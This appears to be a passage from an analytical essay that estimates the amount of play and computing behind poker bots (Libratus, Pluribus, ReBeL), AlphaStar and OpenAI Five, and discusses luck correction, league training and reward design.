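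Pluribus's search did not need much hardware either. It ran on 28 cores and took about 20 seconds a hand when Pluribus played copies of itself, or 0.16 core hours a hand (calculated). If Libratus used all 3 million of its core hours of solving on its 120,000-hand match, it used 25 core hours a hand (calculated).

Claims that Libratus and Pluribus trained on "trillions of hands" are unsupported. Brown and Sandholm's accounts of their computing give core hours but no total number of training hands. To play a trillion hands while learning its blueprint, Libratus would have needed to play about 46 a second on each core, and Pluribus about 22,000 (calculated). The Libratus rate is easy to believe, but the plausibility of the Pluribus rate depends heavily on whether every branch the program explored counts as a hand.

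### ReBeL and training with search

ReBeL, from Facebook AI Research, was trained more like AlphaZero than earlier poker bots were. It used search during training as well as in matches, and learned its value function from situations that came up in its own play. Brown and colleagues tested how much the choice of training situations mattered in a simplified version of hold'em where the betting starts only in the third round. A value function trained on situations from self-play worked well, while one trained on uniformly random situations learned nothing useful.

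ReBeL, like DeepStack, treats the probabilities of all the private hands as part of the position. It is like a game in which players cannot see their own cards and instead announce how likely they would be to take each action with each possible hand. A referee who can see the cards uses those probabilities to pick an action, and everyone can then update the probability that each player holds each hand. Because no player has private information, a search like AlphaZero's becomes possible, although the position now includes more than a thousand probabilities per player.

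For full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL generated its training data on 90 machines with eight V100 GPUs each. The network trained on 1,750 epochs of 2.56 million examples, or 4.48 billion in total (calculated). Some were repeats, because the program drew them at random from a store of 12 million recent examples that it kept refreshing. Brown and colleagues give no running time, so ReBeL's total GPU hours can't be compared with the computing time of the other programs. Each day on all 720 GPUs would add 17,280 GPU hours (calculated).

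| Program | What it trained on | Computing (published) | Core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 1,579 passes through the whole game | 900 core-years | 7.9 million (calculated) |
| DeepStack | 11 million random situations, for its two main networks | 175 core-years and half a GPU-year | 1.5 million (calculated), plus 4,400 GPU hours (calculated) |
| Libratus | Self-play in a simplified game | 6 million core hours for the blueprint, 25 million in all | 6 million |
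| Pluribus | Self-play in a simplified game | 12,400 core hours | 12,400 |
| ReBeL | 4.48 billion examples from self-play, with repeats (calculated) | 720 GPUs for an unstated time | Unknown |

These totals cover different games. Cepheus essentially solved a small game, while the other bots play much larger games well without solving them, so Cepheus's high total does not mean its method was wasteful.

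### How noisy the results are

A win in poker says much less about skill than a win in Go, because the better player can easily be dealt worse cards. In the main test of Pluribus, five professionals at a time played against one copy of the program for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25.0. The standard error is the typical size of the error that luck leaves in an average. It equals the spread of single results (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of hands, so the spread here was

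25.0 × √10,000 = 2,500 thousandths, or 2.5 big blinds.

That is after a correction for luck, which Brown and Sandholm report cuts the variance by about a factor of nine. Variance is the square of the spread, so the uncorrected spread was about three times as large, or 7.5 big blinds. Reaching the same standard error without the correction would have taken

(7,500 / 25.0)² = 90,000 hands.

The 10,000 hands took 12 days, so 90,000 would have taken 108 days at the same pace (calculated). Without the correction, the standard error over 10,000 hands would have been 75, and a lead of 47.7 could easily have been luck (calculated).

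The correction, called AIVAT, compares what happened with what could have happened. Suppose one card in five would help Pluribus, and its estimated result is a win of 10 big blinds if such a card comes and a loss of 2 if not. Its average before the card is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. The good card comes, and Pluribus wins 9. AIVAT subtracts the estimate of 10 for that card and adds back the average of 0.4, for a corrected result of −0.6. Over many hands the adjustment averages out to zero even if the estimates are wrong, so bad estimates leave more noise but do not favour either side. AIVAT can also adjust for Pluribus's own random choices, because their probabilities are known, but not for its human opponents' choices.

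Even corrected results vary a lot. The professionals in this test played 13 more hands than planned, and including the extra hands would have raised Pluribus's average from 47.7 to 50.9. This implies that Pluribus won about 33 big blinds in those 13 hands (calculated).

Heads-up no-limit is noisier still. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, or by 486 ± 40 after the correction (95% confidence intervals). One of the professionals, Martin Sturc, finished his 3,000 hands ahead by 515 per hand in actual chips, but behind by 70 in the corrected estimate.

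Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable edge. The published errors make it possible to estimate how many uncorrected hands it would take for such an edge to reach twice its standard error:

| Game and source of the spread | Spread of one hand, in big blinds (calculated, except for limit) | Hands needed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads-up limit, Bowling and colleagues | 5 | 40,000 |
| Six-player no-limit, Pluribus | 7.5 | 90,000 |
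| Heads-up no-limit, ReBeL | 16 | 420,000 |
| Heads-up no-limit, DeepStack | 24 | 900,000 |

A program that learned only from whether it won or lost chips would face this noise throughout training. CFR avoids part of it by comparing actions within the same deal. Bowling and colleagues applied the same idea to matches between programs by playing every deal twice, with the seats swapped.

The noise also makes it hard to tell which program is stronger. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading heads-up specialist, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69 after correction. Libratus had beaten him by 29, with an estimated error of 78. The difference of 136 is about 1.3 times its standard error of 104 (calculated), so these matches do not show that ReBeL was better.

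A program's weaknesses also may not show up in a match if its opponent never finds them. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier limit program from Alberta, lost to Cepheus by 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while its 2008 version lost by 22.5. But against the best possible opponent, the 2009 version would have lost 441 per hand and the 2008 version 267. In no-limit, Moravčík and colleagues report that a fairly simple method of finding weaknesses could beat four competition programs by more than 3,000 per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

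## AlphaStar: a million human games, then centuries of StarCraft per agent

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. As in poker, each player has to guess what the other is hiding. A hand of poker ends after a few decisions, but a game of StarCraft lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, with which units, where, and when to look at the game again, so there are roughly 10²⁶ possible actions. Players also choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and strategies.

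DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar in 2019, one in January and one in October. People often confuse them, but the usual figure of 200 years of play applies only to the January version.

### The January and October versions

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the January version, which played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. DeepMind trained many separate networks, or agents, for 14 days on 16 TPUs each, and each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of play. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, equated 200 years with about 10 million ten-minute games. Fitting 200 years into 14 days means playing about 5,200 games at once at normal speed (calculated).

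In December 2018 this version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. But TLO wasn't playing Zerg, his usual race, and AlphaStar could follow its units across the whole map without having to move a camera the way human players do. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

The October version is the one that reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft's official online ladder. It played all three races with a camera-like view and a limit of 22 actions every five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training 12 agents for 44 days. The paper reports the hardware and the speed of training, and the total experience has to be estimated from these.

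| | January version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (published) | 14 days | 44 days |
| TPUs per agent (published) | 16 | 32 |
| TPU-days per agent (calculated) | 224 | 1,408 |
| Simulated years per agent | up to 200 (published) | about 1,100 (estimated below) |
| Games per agent | up to about 10 million (published) | about 59 million (estimated below) |

Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) and PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* wrongly attributed the 200 years of play to the 44-day run. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), a research paper on a rival program, repeated the mistake, listing the 200 years beside the October version's 16,000 simultaneous matches per agent. For both figures to hold over 44 days, each match would have had to run at about a tenth of normal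 speed (calculated).

### Estimating the October version's experience

Half of each agent's TPUs chose actions in its 16,000 matches, and the other half trained its network. Vinyals and colleagues report that the training half processed about 50,000 timesteps a second and used each one twice. The number of new timesteps per second was therefore about

50,000 / 2 = 25,000.

With each action, AlphaStar also chose how long to wait before its next observation, 370 milliseconds on average. One second of training therefore covered

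25,000 × 0.37 = 9,250 seconds of play,

and 44 days covered

9,250 × 44 / 365 ≈ 1,100 years.

At ten minutes a game, that is about 59 million games per agent. Together, the 12 agents played about 700 million games, or about 13,000 years of StarCraft. These totals are estimates calculated from published rates.

The number of matches provides a check on this estimate. At normal speed, 16,000 matches running at once for 44 days would produce about 1,900 years of play per agent (calculated). The estimate is 58% of that, so the average match would have run at a little over half normal speed. That is plausible because each agent's matches shared about 4,200 processor cores, or nearly four matches per core (calculated), and the data centre could reclaim those cores at any time. The 1,900 years is not a strict maximum, because StarCraft can run faster than normal when it doesn't have to draw the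 screen.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) read the published rates the same way when they compared AlphaStar with their own program in *TStarBot-X*. They give 195 new timesteps a second for each of the 128 TPU cores that trained an AlphaStar agent, or about 25,000 a second in total (calculated).

The time between observations is the weakest part of the estimate. The 370 milliseconds may describe the finished agents better than agents early in training, and a diagram in the same paper gives about 200 milliseconds. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind project, recordings of human games contain one action for every 12 steps of the game's clock, or about one every 540 milliseconds. AlphaStar began by copying human play, so its early pace may have been close to that.

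| Average time between observations | Simulated years per agent (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds, from the diagram | 600 |
| 370 milliseconds, from the text | 1,100 |
| 540 milliseconds, from human games | 1,600 |

The estimate also assumes that training ran at full speed for all 44 days, so any interruptions would lower it. Even so, the October agents almost certainly had several times as much experience as the January ones.

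An October agent played more games than AlphaGo Zero did in its 40-day run (29 million) but fewer than AlphaZero did in its longer Go run (140 million). It made far more decisions than either, about 95 billion, compared with 21 billion moves in that AlphaZero run (both figures are calculated).

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating AlphaStar's training run would cost $3,244,032 (12 agents × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8), and The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* gives the same figure. This estimate covers only the TPUs, not the 50,400 processor cores that ran the games or any of the earlier experiments.

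### What the human games provided

Before any self-play, AlphaStar learned to predict players' next actions in 971,000 recorded human games. The players had ratings above 3,500, which put them in the top 22% of the ladder. Mathieu and colleagues report that similar recordings average 11 minutes. At that length, the games contain about 20 years of play, or 2% of the estimated self-play of a single October agent (calculated).

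DeepMind then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss games, this raised their win rate against the "elite" bot, the game's strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, from 87% to 96%. On the ladder, the fine-tuned networks averaged a rating of 3,699, above 84% of players, which is impressive for imitation alone. They had learned a wide range of strategies, but they were still rated about 2,500 points below the players whose wins they had just trained on.

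Human data also shaped the self-play that followed. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, counts three uses of it:

- Every agent started as a copy of the imitation network.
- During self-play, the agents paid a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from that network's.
- In some games, the main agents received a strategy from a human game, including its first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it.

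Vinyals and colleagues explain the need for this with the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. To discover that aircraft are better, it would have to follow a precise sequence of actions over thousands of timesteps to build them, and then use them well. Almost any partial attempt makes it more likely to lose, so training discourages the attempt long before the program can win with aircraft.

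DeepMind tested how much human data contributed in smaller runs, using one map, only Protoss, and 10 billion timesteps. That is about a tenth of an October agent's estimated training, or 117 years of play at 370 milliseconds per timestep (calculated). A bot that does nothing is rated 0, and by DeepMind's formula a 400-point lead means winning about 84% of games.

| Program | Elo rating (published) |
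|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

After roughly a century of play, the program trained without human data was still weaker than the "very easy" bot. A program that started by imitating human games was far stronger. Self-play without the penalty then added only 84 points, and the penalty added another 380. Much of the value of the human games therefore came from keeping AlphaStar close to human strategies while it practised.

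The test does not show whether self-play from scratch would have worked with more time. In October, DeepMind wrote that there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. But Silver had said in January that an early version trained only by self-play had beaten the built-in bots with basic strategies. OpenAI Five also learned Dota 2 without imitating people, although its designers gave it extra rewards during the game.

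Most of the benefit of imitation probably did not require a million human games. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 4,638 games and another on 105,034, and both peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against the elite bot. The players' skill made more difference, as training on 17,173 games between stronger players raised the peak to about 85%. The set of 105,034 games did help once they also increased the number of examples in each training step.

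An agent can also learn more from recorded games than how to imitate the players. Mathieu and colleagues trained a value function on the results of 1.4 million human games and used it to improve the policy, without training on any new games. Their best agents beat AlphaStar's original imitation agent 90% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn research judgment from old decisions with known results, although few fields have close to 1.4 million of them.

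### The league

In StarCraft, a program that cycles through strategies during self-play can forget how to beat its older versions. Vinyals and colleagues measured this in their smaller runs. An agent trained only against itself reached a respectable Elo rating of 1,519, but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%. With half the training games played against past versions, that average was 71% and the rating was slightly higher, at 1,540.

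For the full run, DeepMind built a league, a growing pool of opponents made of the 12 agents in training and frozen copies of their earlier versions. By the end, the league had created almost 900 players. The 12 agents had different jobs:

- **Three main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on the current main agents, 50% on past players from the whole league, and the remaining 15% mostly on old opponents that they could no longer beat.
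- **Three main exploiters** trained only against the main agents and their past versions, looking for weaknesses.
- **Six league exploiters** trained against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

Choosing past opponents at random would waste many games on players that an agent already beats almost every time. The league instead picked each opponent with a probability proportional to

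(1 − *x*)ᵖ,

where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and *p* controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Take three past opponents that an agent beats 95%, 60% and 30% of the time, and let *p* be 2 (an assumed value). The weights are 0.0025, 0.16 and 0.49, so the agent plays them in about 0.4%, 25% and 75% of these games (calculated). The result of a game against the first opponent would have carried only 0.29 bits on average, compared with 0.88 for the third (calculated).

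A new exploiter could lose nearly every game against a main agent. When its chance of winning was below 20%, it played some of its games against older versions of the main agents. Each version was weighted by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the exploiter's chance of beating it. This weight is highest for versions the exploiter beats half the time.

The league greatly increased the computation needed for training, as Zhang and colleagues also note. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so about 10,000 of the estimated 13,000 years went into training opponents that never played the ranked games (calculated). Exploiters also lost much of what they had learned when they were reset to the imitation network. A main exploiter was reset every time it added a copy of itself to the league, and a league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset each time it added one. Only the main agents trained without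 being reset for the full 1,100 years.

In the smaller runs, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. After the full run, Vinyals and colleagues looked for circles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these circles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The exploiters had found many specialised strategies, and the main agents had mostly learned to deal with them without cycling between strategies.

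The league was difficult to scale down. Han and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent copied its design but generated new experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. Within days, their main agent settled on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring. They had to add exploiters trained on particular human strategies and hand-written rules about which units to build. After 57 days of training, the improved program, TStarBot-X, beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1.

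Wang and colleagues used less play and no hand-written rules. Each agent in their league had about 30 years of play, and their program beat two top professionals 2–0 each. It played only Terran and trained on a single map, under conditions similar to those of the January AlphaStar, so the fairest comparison is with that version's 200 years. The later program used almost seven times less experience per agent (calculated), but the matches were too short to show which program was stronger.

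### How strong AlphaStar was

DeepMind tested the October version in anonymous games on the official ladder. For each race, the imitation network played 30 games, a version of the main agent with 27 days of training played 60, and the final version played another 30.

| Final agent | Rating (published) | Wins in 30 games (published) | Standard error of the rating (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | about 155 |
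| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | about 130 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | about 130 |

The standard errors come from the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used for the ratings. An agent rated *r* beats an opponent rated *s* with probability

Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The calculation treats all of an agent's opponents as equally strong, so it is only approximate. But even a large error would not change the overall result. If the Zerg agent's true rating were two standard errors lower, it would still be above about 99.5% of players. The published average for the three agents is above 99.8%.

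The gain from the last part of training is less certain. After 27 days, or about 680 simulated years on the same estimate, the agents were already in the top 0.5%. DeepMind stopped testing them while their ratings were still rising, because the accounts were no longer anonymous. These agents were therefore probably better than their ratings, and the final 17 days of training probably added less than the difference in ratings.

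Anonymous games also gave opponents little chance to study AlphaStar and prepare for it. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Some of its strength came from its control. Liu found that, in the Protoss games, AlphaStar made about 58% more effective actions per minute than its opponents, excluding camera movements. It also never misclicked. TLO, who advised DeepMind and is an author of the paper, thought its control was excellent but not beyond what a person could achieve in theory.

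StarCraft programs can now beat the game's built-in bots without starting from imitation or years of self-play. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents the game and an empty file, and asked them to write a program that could play without further help from the model. In three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra wrote programs that won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games against the elite bot, averaging about 14 wins within an hour of starting work. In another three attempts, its programs won 16, 5 and 12 games against the strongest bot that cheats. DeepMind put the elite bot at around the level of a human gold-league player, four leagues below Grandmaster, so these results do not show that the programs could match AlphaStar. GPT-6-astra had also learned about programming and games beforehand, whereas AlphaStar's networks had to learn StarCraft from recordings and play.

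## OpenAI Five: 45,000 years of Dota 2

DeepMind published training speeds for the final AlphaStar but no total. OpenAI reported that its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, trained on about 45,000 years of play. That is more than three times the estimate for AlphaStar's whole league. A second program, Rerun, then became stronger than OpenAI Five with about a sixth as much play.

OpenAI Five did not learn from human games or search ahead. OpenAI (2018) reported in June of that year that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games. After several hours they collected gold and fought over the middle of the map, and after several days they used basic human strategies. Each hour of training contained 7.5 years of play (calculated).

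| Date | Experience (published) | Games of 45 minutes (calculated) | Timesteps (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 180 years a day | 2.1 million a day | 43 billion a day |
| August 2018 | about 10,000 years in total | 117 million | 2.4 trillion |
| April 2019 | about 45,000 years in total | 526 million | 10.7 trillion |

The April total comes from OpenAI (2019), which also gives an average of 250 years of play a day over the 180 days on which training ran. The project took ten months because the team often restarted or went back to an earlier version. To produce 250 years a day at half of real-time speed, OpenAI's machines had to run about 180,000 games at once (calculated).

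The number of games is less certain than the number of years. If training games averaged 30 minutes, 45,000 years of play would equal 788 million games (calculated).

### Compared with a professional's practice

In 2018 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, compared the program's experience with the 12,000 to 20,000 hours he told The Verge a person needs to become a professional. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* reports this range as at least 12,000 hours, and Clayton's *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day* reports it as up to 20,000.

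At 8,760 hours a year, 45,000 years is 394 million hours. That is 20,000 times the higher figure and 33,000 times the lower one (calculated).

Brockman also said that the program played 100 human lifetimes a day. A "lifetime" here is the hours of practice behind a professional career. In June 2018 the program played 1.58 million hours a day, which equals between 79 and 131 such careers (calculated). Those hours add up to 180 years, or a little over two 80-year lives.

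Even the larger ratio may be too low. A person controls one hero at a time, but OpenAI Five used one set of learned parameters for all five heroes on its team, and in most training games for the five opponents too, so an hour of play could provide up to ten hours of experience at controlling a hero. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) counted the five heroes on one team separately and turned 180 years a day into 900. By that count, the final total is 225,000 years (calculated). But the five heroes see nearly the same things at the same time, so five hero-hours from one game provide less to learn from than five from separate games.

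### Rebuilding the total

The technical paper by Berner and colleagues makes it possible to check the 45,000 years. Their log of changes puts training at iteration 220,076 on 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against the world champions. Each iteration contained 32 training steps, and each step used a batch of 983,040 to 3,145,728 timesteps. With the smallest batch throughout, the total is

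220,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 0.1333 seconds ≈ 29,000 years,

and with the largest it is 94,000 years (both calculated). The published total falls between them and would fit an average batch of about 1.5 million timesteps.

The true uncertainty is wider than this range because the calculation assumes that training used every timestep exactly once, while the average number of uses varied between 0.8 and 2.7. If the average had been 2.7 throughout, the 29,000 years would shrink to 11,000 years of new play. If it had been 0.8, some play would never have been used for training, and the 94,000 years would grow to 117,000 (calculated).

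The total also depends on whether a game counts once or once per team. Training can use both teams' decisions when the latest policy plays itself, but only one team's when it plays an older version. With 80% of games against the latest policy, an hour of play can supply 1.8 hours of training data on average. If the batches included data from both teams, the range falls to between 16,000 and 52,000 years on the game's own clock (calculated). The published 45,000 years is still within that range, but would require an average batch of about 2.7 million timesteps.

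Some of OpenAI's play probably contributed nothing to the final program. Only about 8,900 of the 220,000 iterations date from the 72 days between 23 January and 5 April 2019 (calculated), which suggests the team discarded much of its work from that period. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, staff also kept changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later called this frantic search "designing skyscrapers", after the shape of the graph.

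### Computing

Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the day of the championship match and 820 ± 50 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. OpenAI (2018) gives 35 petaflop/s-days for the version that played on 5 August 2018, a figure from a more careful analysis in April 2019.

These figures count only the GPUs that adjusted the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on GPUs that ran the policy to choose actions during games, 30% on processors that ran Dota 2, and 10% on everything else. Scaling up in proportion to cost gives a total of about 2,600 petaflop/s-days (calculated), but this is only a rough guide because a dollar buys fewer operations on an ordinary processor than on a GPU. The estimate also omits small experiments and failed attempts.

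OpenAI Five ran its games on between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores. Over 180 days, that is between 350 million and 750 million core hours (calculated), compared with 6 million for the blueprint of the poker program Libratus and 12,400 for that of Pluribus, another poker program. Dota 2 takes a lot of computation to simulate. OpenAI notes that the game's logic takes milliseconds to advance one frame, while a chess or Go engine takes nanoseconds.

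### Rerun

While OpenAI Five was training, Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions of the game with new items and abilities, and OpenAI gradually gave the program more information and more control. Restarting training after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed a method it called "surgery" to carry the trained network over to the new setup without losing skill.

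To give the network a new input, such as the time until a bonus appears on the map, the engineers add connections for it and set their strengths to zero. At first the new input has no effect, so the program plays exactly as before. Training then strengthens the connections if they are useful. OpenAI made more than twenty such changes in ten months.

To find out how much time this had saved, OpenAI trained Rerun from random parameters on the final version of everything. Training began on 18 May 2019 and took about two months. Berner and colleagues give the end date as both 12 June and 12 July, but only the July date matches that duration. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute. Its batch size was constant at 983,040 timesteps, so each iteration contained about 49 days of play (calculated).

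The team measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a program that plays at random scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

| Iteration | Day of training | TrueSkill (published) | Simulated years (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 13 | 210 | 2,000 |
| 23,000 | 20 | 232 | 3,100 |
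| 43,000 | 33 | 245 | 5,700 |
| 54,000 | 42 | 258 | 7,200 |

Rerun therefore overtook the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions after between 5,700 and 7,200 years of play, or after about 6,700 if its rating rose steadily between the last two rows of the table. It probably reached its win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five after iteration 54,000, because its four-point lead at that iteration corresponds to winning only about two games in three (calculated). If training continued at the same pace until 12 July, Rerun ended with about 9,300 years of play (calculated).

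OpenAI's computing figures suggest that these years are comparable with the ones it published. OpenAI says training had used eight times as much computing by April 2019 as by the tournament in August 2018. About 700 of the 800 petaflop/s-days it reported therefore went into the last 35,000 years, or 50 years per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days would have produced 7,500 years (all calculated). This is close to the estimate from Rerun's batches, so OpenAI probably counted years in much the same way. If that method counts both teams, however, Rerun's 7,200 years amount to about 4,000 on the game's clock.

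Rerun's total better measures how much experience the skill needed: about 84 million games, or between 3,200 and 5,300 times a professional's practice (calculated). The 45,000 years are how much play OpenAI Five took to reach that skill while its developers were still working out how to train it. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost to professionals despite having played about 10,000 years, more than Rerun needed. Its network then had little more than a quarter as many parameters as Rerun's, and its training settings and the game information it received were less developed.

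Anyone working on a new problem would need an amount of play closer to OpenAI Five's than to Rerun's, because Rerun used settings found through OpenAI Five's ten months of trial and error. Surgery took much less play than retraining from scratch would have. By Berner and colleagues' rough estimate, twenty complete retrainings at two months each would have taken 40 months, or about 144,000 years of play (calculated). But surgery had a drawback, since OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

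The order in which the program encountered parts of the game also mattered. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that a hero drops on dying, so the enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five first encountered it after months of training and coped. Rerun had every item from the start, and the Rapier could make its play progressively worse. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the program's skill kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards so erratic that the value function could no longer predict them.

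### Grades long before the result

Neither program had to wait for the end of a game to learn whether it was playing well. OpenAI gave points for events that experienced players regard as good or bad:

| Event | Reward (published) |
|---|---|
| Destroying a barracks | 6 for every hero on the team |
| Winning the game | 5 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 for every hero on the team |
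| Dying | −1 for that hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 for that hero |

By these weights, a hero earns as much reward from collecting 833 gold as from winning (calculated). Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn points faster, so OpenAI cut every reward except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play. It also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain by, say, leaving each other alone to collect gold.

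A shared reward makes it hard to tell which hero deserves the credit. OpenAI used a setting called "team spirit", τ, to divide the points. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the first receives 7.6 and each of the others 0.6 when τ is 0.3. When τ is 1, all five receive 2 (calculated). A low τ worked better at the start, when each hero still had to learn the basics of fighting, and OpenAI raised τ as training went on.

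The program can learn without these points, but more slowly. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a program only on whether it won or lost. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with roughly 105 for a hand-written bot that can defeat beginners, but it needed far more play than a program with the full set of rewards. In an earlier test with one hero on each side, OpenAI found that training on results alone was about ten times slower and stopped improving at the level of semi-professionals. Nobody has tried training on results alone at the scale of Rerun. Researchers have also tested sparse rewards in Generals.io, a smaller strategy game.

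Intermediate rewards can also hide improvements. A member of the team discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unaltered version. Training had never produced this change, probably because it left the total points about the same. The points, which the designers chose using their knowledge of Dota 2, were a good but imperfect substitute for winning.

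OpenAI Five still needed to look far ahead, even though it received rewards before the game ended. Berner and colleagues took a program trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with different ones. Longer horizons raised its win rate, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), though each extension helped less. OpenAI lengthened OpenAI Five's own horizon from one minute to 14. With a three-minute horizon, a victory 40 minutes away counts for about two millionths of its full value, and with a 14-minute horizon it counts for nearly 6% (calculated). OpenAI had expected to need new methods for planning over such long periods, but found that ordinary ones worked with enough computing power.

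### Bigger batches, old data and repeated data

Several smaller experiments tested how efficiently the method used its experience by comparing how many updates each run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. They covered roughly the first week of training and used an eighth of Rerun's batch size, so their results may not apply to later stages.

**Batch size.** Some of Rerun's 7,200 years of play probably made training faster without making the program more skilled. Training with Rerun's batch size reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as training with a batch one-eighth as large, but used 3.2 times as much play (calculated). Berner and colleagues estimate that with the smaller batch, Rerun might have taken five months instead of two. By the same arithmetic, it would have needed about 2,200 years of play (calculated). They suspect that large batches help more as the program improves,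 in which case the smaller batch would have saved less play.

Early in the project, machines played whole games before sending off the results. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and updates based on this stale data were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the data came from the current version of the network or the one before. Deliberately delaying the data by about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run that lasted months, slowed learning considerably.

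A run that required perfectly fresh data, with no delay and each piece used at most once, improved about as much per update as the normal system. But it took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150, because the machines had to wait for each other.

**Repeated data.** Using each piece of data two or three times halved the speed of learning. At about six uses, the program failed to reach a rating of 75. The team made the program reuse data by running fewer machines to play games while training continued at the same rate. A run that used each piece twice therefore got half as many new games per update. If it needed twice as many updates, it used about as many new games in total as a run without reuse (calculated), so the reuse saved no games and wasted computing.

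Even when each example was used once on average, some were repeated, because training drew examples at random. With purely random draws, about 37% of the data would go unused and 26% would be used more than once (calculated). This may explain why a run that played twice as many games as it could train on eventually did slightly better than all the others.

These results are discouraging for anyone with a fixed set of graded outcomes, who cannot produce new decisions on demand and would gain little from studying the old ones again. However, the results apply to one training method. The final AlphaStar agents used each timestep twice, and DeepMind later improved a policy using recorded StarCraft games, without any new play. Berner and colleagues call for methods that cope better with old data, and OpenAI named reducing the "massive amounts of experience" as a next challenge for the field.

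### What the program could play, and whom it beat

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | A team in the top 0.05% of players | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
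| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

Two wins against OG are weak evidence that OpenAI Five was stronger, since an equally strong team would win both games a quarter of the time. But OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professionals after August 2018. A program with an 80% chance of winning each game would win all 12 only about 7% of the time (calculated).

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games that counted as wins. Excluding the abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0% (calculated). Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

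The program lost one game on 5 August, after the audience chose its heroes. It estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before that game started, and at 95% and 76% before the two games it won, in which it picked its own heroes. OpenAI had noticed that an output trained to predict the winner during play could also rate a line-up on the first frame, and used it to compare all 11 million possible match-ups. By the end of that month the program had played fewer than 11 games per match-up on average (calculated), so it must have judged most line-ups from experience with similar ones. A researcher choosing a project does something close to this, rating a plan before anyone has acted on it, but the program had over a hundred million finished games to learn from.

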